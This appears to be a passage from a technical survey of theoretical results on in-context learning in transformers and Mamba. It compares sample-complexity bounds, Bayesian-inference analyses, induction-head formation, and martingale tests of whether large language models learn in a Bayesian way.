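*Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (Kuwataka and Suzuki, 2025) aims to remove both the assumption of a shared link function and an error that remains for fixed d and r, however long the prompt is. The error arises because the softmax output also contains powers of ⟨x, β⟩ above the g-th. These powers become negligible as the dimension grows.

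Their remedy goes beyond in-context learning, because it changes parameters for each prompt. They replace Γ with Γ + uuᵀ and train the single vector u to match β. Training on the true labels from the start would be slow, since the signal at a random u shrinks as a power of r, with an exponent that grows with Q. The first step therefore fits u to the output of the pretrained attention layer, which already depends on β through the lower exponent g. Stochastic gradient descent on the true labels then brings u close to β, and a final regression refits the MLP layer to the task's own σ. The prediction uses u and the MLP layer but not attention.

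This takes about r^(g+2) test examples, more than Nishikawa and colleagues need, but each task may have a different σ. For a sufficiently large fixed d, the error also approaches the noise level as the prompt and the network width grow.

Kuwataka and Suzuki's experiments partly undercut the motivation. They trained a 2-layer GPT-2 on mixtures of He₃ and He₄ whose proportions varied between tasks. In-context learning alone worked well on new mixtures from the same range, and the updates added almost nothing. Kuwataka and Suzuki suggest that a second layer lets the network fit the link function in context, as in the model of Oko and colleagues. The updates clearly helped only when the test mixtures came from a wider range than the training mixtures.

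### The same trick without softmax

Oh and colleagues asked whether Mamba, an architecture that reads a sequence one token at a time, can do the same. Mamba's computation grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, while attention's grows with the square of the length. In their simplified version, a Mamba layer reduces to linear attention with a gate that multiplies each example by a sigmoid of its label. The gate is nonlinear in the label, and they prove that it lowers the information exponent to g, as the exponential does. The test prompt then needs about r^(3g) examples.

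They also describe the pretraining data requirement as an improvement, because its exponents depend on g and no longer on Q. The nonlinearity of the MLP layer makes this possible by transforming the signal in the gradient. But the exponents are still large, since the theorem requires about T = r^(3g)·d⁶ tasks and more than T²·d⁴ = r^(6g)·d¹⁶ examples per prompt. Nishikawa and colleagues require more examples than this only if Q is above 14. The model is also more restricted, because its input already includes all products of two coordinates, and the shared subspace consists of r of the original coordinates, so pretraining only has to identify them.

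In the experiments, Mamba and the transformer performed about equally after pretraining on prompts of 64 examples. With only 16 examples per prompt, the transformer performed much worse, while Mamba's performance hardly changed. Mamba may therefore have an advantage here that the present bounds are too loose to explain.

The four results compare as follows, without constants and logarithms:

| Result | Test examples | Cubic with r = 8 | Pretraining, first stage | Link function |
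|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oko and colleagues | r^(4P) | 69 billion | d^(Q+1)·r^Q tasks | varies |
| Nishikawa and colleagues | r^(3g/2) | 23 | r²·d^(Q+2) tasks, as many examples each | shared |
| Kuwataka and Suzuki | r^(g+2) | 512 | r²·d^(Q+2) tasks, as many examples each | varies |
| Oh and colleagues | r^(3g) | 512 | r^(3g)·d⁶ tasks, r^(6g)·d¹⁶ examples each | shared |

### Fixed and learned features side by side

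The table's entries are all upper bounds, so a smaller one does not prove that an architecture is better. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, an EPFL study by Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), calculates the actual errors of two simple models on the same tasks. The kernel learner applies a fixed nonlinear feature map and then linear attention. The feature learner applies linear attention to the raw inputs and then passes the resulting number through a learned function. This is the same order as in the network of Nishikawa and colleagues, but without the softmax.

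With unlimited pretraining and many tasks, the kernel learner recovers the function in stages, needing on the order of d^k examples for the degree-k part. The feature learner begins to recover all parts together at on the order of d examples, because it only has to find the direction from the prompt.

The test function in their experiments has three quarters of its variance in the linear part and one quarter in the quadratic part. With n = n* = 4d examples and large d, their formulas give an error of about 0.30 for the feature learner and 0.44 for the kernel learner. Always answering zero would give an error of 1. If the prompt length grows only in proportion to d, the kernel learner misses the quadratic part completely, so its error cannot fall below 0.25.

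Gu and colleagues prove these scalings for link functions σ with a linear part, which makes the average of labels times inputs point towards β. Oko and colleagues exclude such functions. The comparison therefore confirms that extracting the direction first helps, but it doesn't test whether softmax can find the direction when σ has no linear part. Gu and colleagues also let β point anywhere in d dimensions instead of restricting it to a shared subspace, so pretraining cannot improve the features by discarding irrelevant directions.

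For limited pretraining, Gu and colleagues use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous, but its predictions agreed closely with their simulations. In this setting, the kernel learner can outperform the feature learner on tasks seen in pretraining. In one experiment, with d = 32 and 1,024 examples per prompt, only 24 tasks appeared in pretraining. After 1.2 million training prompts, the kernel learner's error on those tasks was 0.037, compared with 0.046 for the feature learner. On new tasks, its error was 0.657, compared with 0.354. The kernel learner's attention matrix has about 312,000 entries, compared with 1,024 for the feature learner, which gives it more capacity to fit the particular tasks it was trained on. This advantage disappears as the number of pretraining tasks grows.

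A longer prompt at test time always helps the kernel learner but can hurt the feature learner, because the feature learner's final function is tuned to the amount of noise in prompts of the training length.

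## In-context learning as Bayesian inference, and how far it applies to language models

The results so far each concern one family of functions and one way of fitting it. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, instead ask how close a trained network comes to the best prediction that any method could make from a prompt. They also allow several types of task, so the network has to infer whether a prompt comes from, say, linear regression or regression on a list of nonlinear functions.

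### The best possible prediction

Suppose the examples in a prompt leave only two functions possible. One has probability 0.8 and gives 5 at the query, and the other has probability 0.2 and gives 0. Predicting 5 has an expected squared error of 0.2 · 25 = 5. Predicting the probability-weighted average, 4, has an expected squared error of 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 16 = 4, the lowest possible.

In general, let μ be the average of f(x) over all functions, weighted by their probabilities given the prompt. For any prediction a,

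E [ (a − f(x))² ] = (a − μ)² + Var f(x),

where the expectation and the variance use the same probabilities. The variance does not depend on a, so the best choice is a = μ. In Bayesian terms, the distribution of tasks in pretraining is the prior, the probabilities given the examples are the posterior, and μ is the posterior mean.

The first term, averaged over prompts, is the Bayes gap, the distance between the trained model and the posterior mean. The second is the posterior variance, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the examples. In the small case above, a model that predicts 5 has a gap of 1 and a posterior variance of 4. More pretraining can reduce only the gap, because the posterior variance falls, on average, only as the prompt gets longer.

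### How fast the gap shrinks

Wakayama and Suzuki bound the gap for a transformer with uniform attention. One network turns each labelled example into m non-negative numbers that sum to one, the attention layer averages these over the examples, and a second network computes the prediction from the average and the query. In the proof, the m numbers record roughly which cell of the (d + 1)-dimensional space of inputs and labels an example falls in, so the average is like a blurred histogram of the examples. Averaging discards the order of the examples, but the posterior mean does not depend on order, because the examples are independent draws once the task is fixed.

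For the parameters that best fit the pretraining data, and up to logarithms, the bound is

Bayes gap ≲ m^(−2α/(d+1)) + m/(nT) + 1/T.

Here α, which is at most 1, is the smoothness of the posterior mean, which limits how much the best prediction can change when the examples or the query move slightly. The first term is the error from detail lost between the cells of the histogram. The second is the error from fitting m features to nT training examples. Longer pretraining prompts did not reduce the corresponding term in the bound of Kim and colleagues, but they help here because the training loss scores a prediction after every example in a prompt, not just after the last. The 1/T remains because all the predictions in one prompt concern the same task.

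With the best m, the first two terms become (nT)^(−2α/(d+1+2α)). For α = 1, d = 4, n = 10,000 and T = 1,000,000 tasks, that is about 0.0014, ignoring constants.

### How many examples reveal the type of task

The second theorem concerns the posterior variance and holds for any architecture. It compares a predictor that has to infer the type with the minimax error for the true type alone. For K equally likely types and functions bounded by B, the extra cost of not knowing the type is at most

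5B² (K − 1) ( e^(−Dn*/2) + e^(−Cn*) ),  with C = D² / (8(ν² + bD/2)).

D is the average evidence per example, measured as the gain in the log-odds of the true type over a wrong one. The constants ν and b describe how much that evidence varies between examples. Rarer types take longer to identify.

The bound falls exponentially with the number of examples, n*, but its constants determine how many examples are needed before it is informative. With two types, B = 1 and D = ν = b = 1, C is 1/12 and the bound is 5(e^(−n*/2) + e^(−n*/12)). The variance of a function bounded by 1 cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until n* = 20, where it is 0.94. At 50 examples it is about 0.08.

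Even these constants are optimistic. With Gaussian noise and b = 1, ν² must be at least 2D, because the average likelihood ratio is exactly 1. At best, C is then D/20, and the bound becomes informative at 33 examples for D = 1 and at about 320 for D = 0.1. Whether "a few examples" are enough therefore depends on how distinct the types are. The number of types matters much less. With C = 1/12, going from 2 types to 1,001 adds only about 83 examples.

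A third theorem covers the case where the inputs change between pretraining and test but the tasks and noise stay the same. The Bayes gap then changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new prompts, which is the average distance one would have to move the old prompts to turn them into the new ones. The posterior variance also depends on the new inputs, but not on the pretrained model. Wakayama and Suzuki's estimates of how sharply the network's output can change with its input imply that the constant can grow slightly faster than m, so the features that shrink the gap on familiar inputs also weaken this guarantee.

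### The GPT-2 experiments

Wakayama and Suzuki tested the theory on a 12-layer GPT-2 with d = 5 and two types of task. One was linear regression, and the other applied tanh to each input coordinate first. Both have an exact formula for the posterior mean, so they could measure the Bayes gap directly, which none of the group's earlier experiments had done.

The gap generally fell as n or T increased. Wakayama and Suzuki pooled the runs and fitted the curve a + b(nT)^(−β) + c/T, which explained most of the variation (R² = 0.912). R² was only 0.030 for a curve in T alone and 0.016 for one in n alone. These fits show that both sample sizes matter, but they are weak evidence for the product nT in particular, because the runs varied both n and T and any curve that ignored one of them would fit badly. A curve with separate exponents for n and T would have been a fairer comparison. Wakayama and Suzuki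 claim support only for the general trend, not for the constants or exponents.

After 12.8 million pretraining prompts, the gap was below 0.01. The network's error followed that of the exact posterior mean, and after three or four examples it was nearly as low as that of an "oracle" that knows the task type. But these types were easy to tell apart. The weights were scattered around +3 for the linear tasks and around −3 for the tanh tasks, so one example is usually enough to identify the type from whether the label has the same sign as the sum of its inputs.

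A harder test added a third type. At the lowest noise level, the exact posterior assigned the wrong types a combined probability of only 0.1% after five examples. Yet the exact posterior mean had an error of 0.109, compared with 0.013 for the oracle and 0.156 for the transformer. Most of the remaining error thus came from not knowing the type, presumably because the few prompts that stay ambiguous produce very large errors.

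### Is it "provably Bayesian"?

The title goes further than the theorems. The ideal predictor is the posterior mean because the loss is squared error, and this would be equally true for a recurrent network or a lookup table. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, make a similar argument for the loss that language models use. That loss is lowest when the model predicts the true distribution of the next token given everything before it. For a stationary source, the uncertainty in this distribution never rises as the context grows. A model that comes close to the minimum loss must therefore improve with context, whatever its architecture. Riechers and colleagues limit the argument to contexts like those in training.

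The substantial claim is that a network trained on finite data gets close to the ideal prediction, the posterior mean. The proof has three restrictions. It covers only uniform attention, which gives every example the same weight. It assumes the best-fitting parameters without showing that gradient descent finds them. It also requires exchangeable examples, meaning that their order carries no information. The result concerns only the network's outputs, averaged over prompts like those in pretraining, so a network could satisfy it without representing a posterior internally.

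Wakayama and Suzuki address most of these points. They stress that only the bound on the gap depends on uniform attention. They also prove that averaging any model's predictions over all orders of the examples never increases its error, so ignoring order loses nothing when the examples are exchangeable. They concede that order may matter if someone chooses each example based on earlier ones, or if the data drift within a prompt, and they describe their analysis as a baseline. Extending the bound to softmax attention is difficult because the weights depend on the whole prompt. They offer the GPT-2 results as evidence that the same trends appear with softmax attention, although they removed the network's positional embeddings, which makes it easier for the network to ignore order.

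### From regression to language models

Like Kim and colleagues, Wakayama and Suzuki treat the pretraining data of language models as practically infinite, and they conclude that the Bayes gap is close to zero. The remaining error would then all be posterior variance, which only a better prompt can reduce. They add that benchmarks with few examples mainly test whether a model recognises the task, while benchmarks with many examples also test how well it learns within the task.

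Their own bound does not guarantee so small a gap. Its exponent is at best 2/(d + 3), so with d = 20, halving the bound takes about 2,900 times as much data. Leaving out constants, the bound at nT = 10¹³ is 0.07 for d = 20 and 0.94 for d = 1,000. The actual gap may be far smaller, since this is an upper bound and language may have much lower-dimensional structure. But then structure that the theorem does not include would explain the small gap.

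In his slides *新しいスケーリング則と学習理論* ("New scaling laws and learning theory"), Suzuki (2025) similarly interpreted the bound of Kim and colleagues as a scaling law in the number of test examples, which holds once the model has seen enough tasks to stop memorising and start generalising. He ended by asking whether scaling alone can produce general logical reasoning.

### When two mechanisms fit the same data

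Unlike regression data, a language prompt also does not arrive as labelled pairs. Kawata, Song and colleagues, including Suzuki and Alberto Bietti of the Flatiron Institute, studied a task closer to text in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025). Each sequence contains a special "trigger" token followed by an output token, and when the trigger appears again, the model has to repeat the output token. An induction head does this by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Interpretability researchers had already found such attention heads in trained language models.

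In the pretraining sequences, the number ℓ of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger equals the number of irrelevant tokens between the two triggers. If ℓ = 3, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9 and the answer is at position 5. A model can therefore also learn "at position 9, copy position 5". This positional shortcut gives the right answer on every training sequence, but it fails when the two gaps differ.

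Kawata and colleagues analyse a single softmax-attention layer after one gradient step on each of its two weight matrices. If length ℓ has probability q_ℓ, the shortcut for that length gets a strength of about q_ℓ/ℓ. The induction signal does not depend on position, so it adds up over all lengths, but it is divided among the N different triggers. What matters is therefore the ratio

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ).

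The model generalises to unequal gaps below a threshold of order 1/N and fails on some of them above another threshold of the same order. R is 1 if ℓ is always 3, and falls to 0.27 if ℓ is uniform between 3 and 8.

Long gaps lower R efficiently. With N = 10, a uniform distribution over lengths has to extend to about 12,000 before R reaches 1/10 if the lengths start at 1, but only to 26 if they start at 10. The distribution that requires the least computation gives each length ℓ from 1 to N a probability proportional to ℓ, which makes all the shortcuts equally weak.

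The experiments matched the theory. A wider range of lengths improved accuracy on unequal gaps, and more triggers made the task harder. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, but the transition was less sharp. The theory simplifies the problem by assuming that each token's representation already contains the identity of the previous token, which an earlier layer would normally have to supply.

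This result shows a limit of the Bayesian account. Both mechanisms predict the training sequences perfectly, so both have a Bayes gap of zero on those sequences, and the loss is the same for both. What the model does with an unfamiliar prompt depends on how training proceeds and how varied the data are.

Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), again with Suzuki, dropped the labelled pairs too. In *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, each sequence follows s_(t+1) = W s_t, with a new matrix W for each sequence, and the model learns to predict the next element. So each element is the label of the one before it, and the order matters.

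Sander and colleagues prove that the best linear-attention layer of a restricted form estimates W with one gradient step on the squared prediction errors, then applies the estimate to the latest element. These are the same two steps as in linear regression, but the training objective here is next-token prediction. The proof assumes that all the matrices W commute, which makes them diagonal in a common basis, and that each token already includes a copy of its predecessor. They also show that an earlier softmax layer can supply that copy, and they use experiments to study matrices that do not commute.

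The example also contains a Bayes gap that pretraining cannot remove. There is no noise, and the first element is a vector of ones, so the second element determines the diagonal of W exactly. The posterior variance is zero from then on, but the layer can still take only one gradient step.

### Tests on real language models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes tested directly for Bayesian behaviour using the martingale property, which can be checked without knowing the model's prior. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin tosses and gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next one. If it then generates 49 more tosses itself, its probability of heads on the following toss may change in any single run, but the average over many runs should still be 0.6, because the generated tosses contain no new information. Any Bayesian predictor that treats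 the tosses as exchangeable must pass this test.

Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on synthetic data with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held over short generated sequences, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as Bayesian inference would require. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

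The finding counts against Bayesian inference with exchangeable examples, the kind Wakayama and Suzuki analyse, but it does not exclude a broader kind. Ordinary text changes as it goes on, so an ideal predictor of text would allow for drift even in a list of coin tosses and could fail the test for that reason.

The shape of learning curves provides evidence on the other side. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived how the probability of the next correct example should rise if a model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If correct examples have probability 0.9 under the right task and 0.3 under a rival, and the model initially gives the right task a probability of 0.1, the predicted probabilities after zero to four examples are 0.36, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.84.

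Arora and colleagues fitted this curve to small GPT-2 models trained on text from five artificial sources. When fitted to only the first 5% of each learning curve, it predicted the rest with a relative error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law and higher errors for two other formulas. When fitted to whole learning curves, it was slightly less accurate than all three. The fitted prior was roughly uniform over the five sources, as it should have been. They also report that the curve accurately predicts in-context learning in language models with 1 to 405 billion parameters.

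A good fit is weaker evidence than a passed martingale test would be. The formula multiplies the number of examples by a free "efficiency" parameter, which Arora and colleagues added because an example may consist of several tokens and some examples are more informative than others. A model that consistently over- or under-reacts to evidence could therefore fit as well as one that follows Bayes' rule exactly. The two studies are compatible because a language model may converge on the right task along a roughly Bayesian curve while its individual predictions still drift in ways that exact inference on exchangeable data would rule out.
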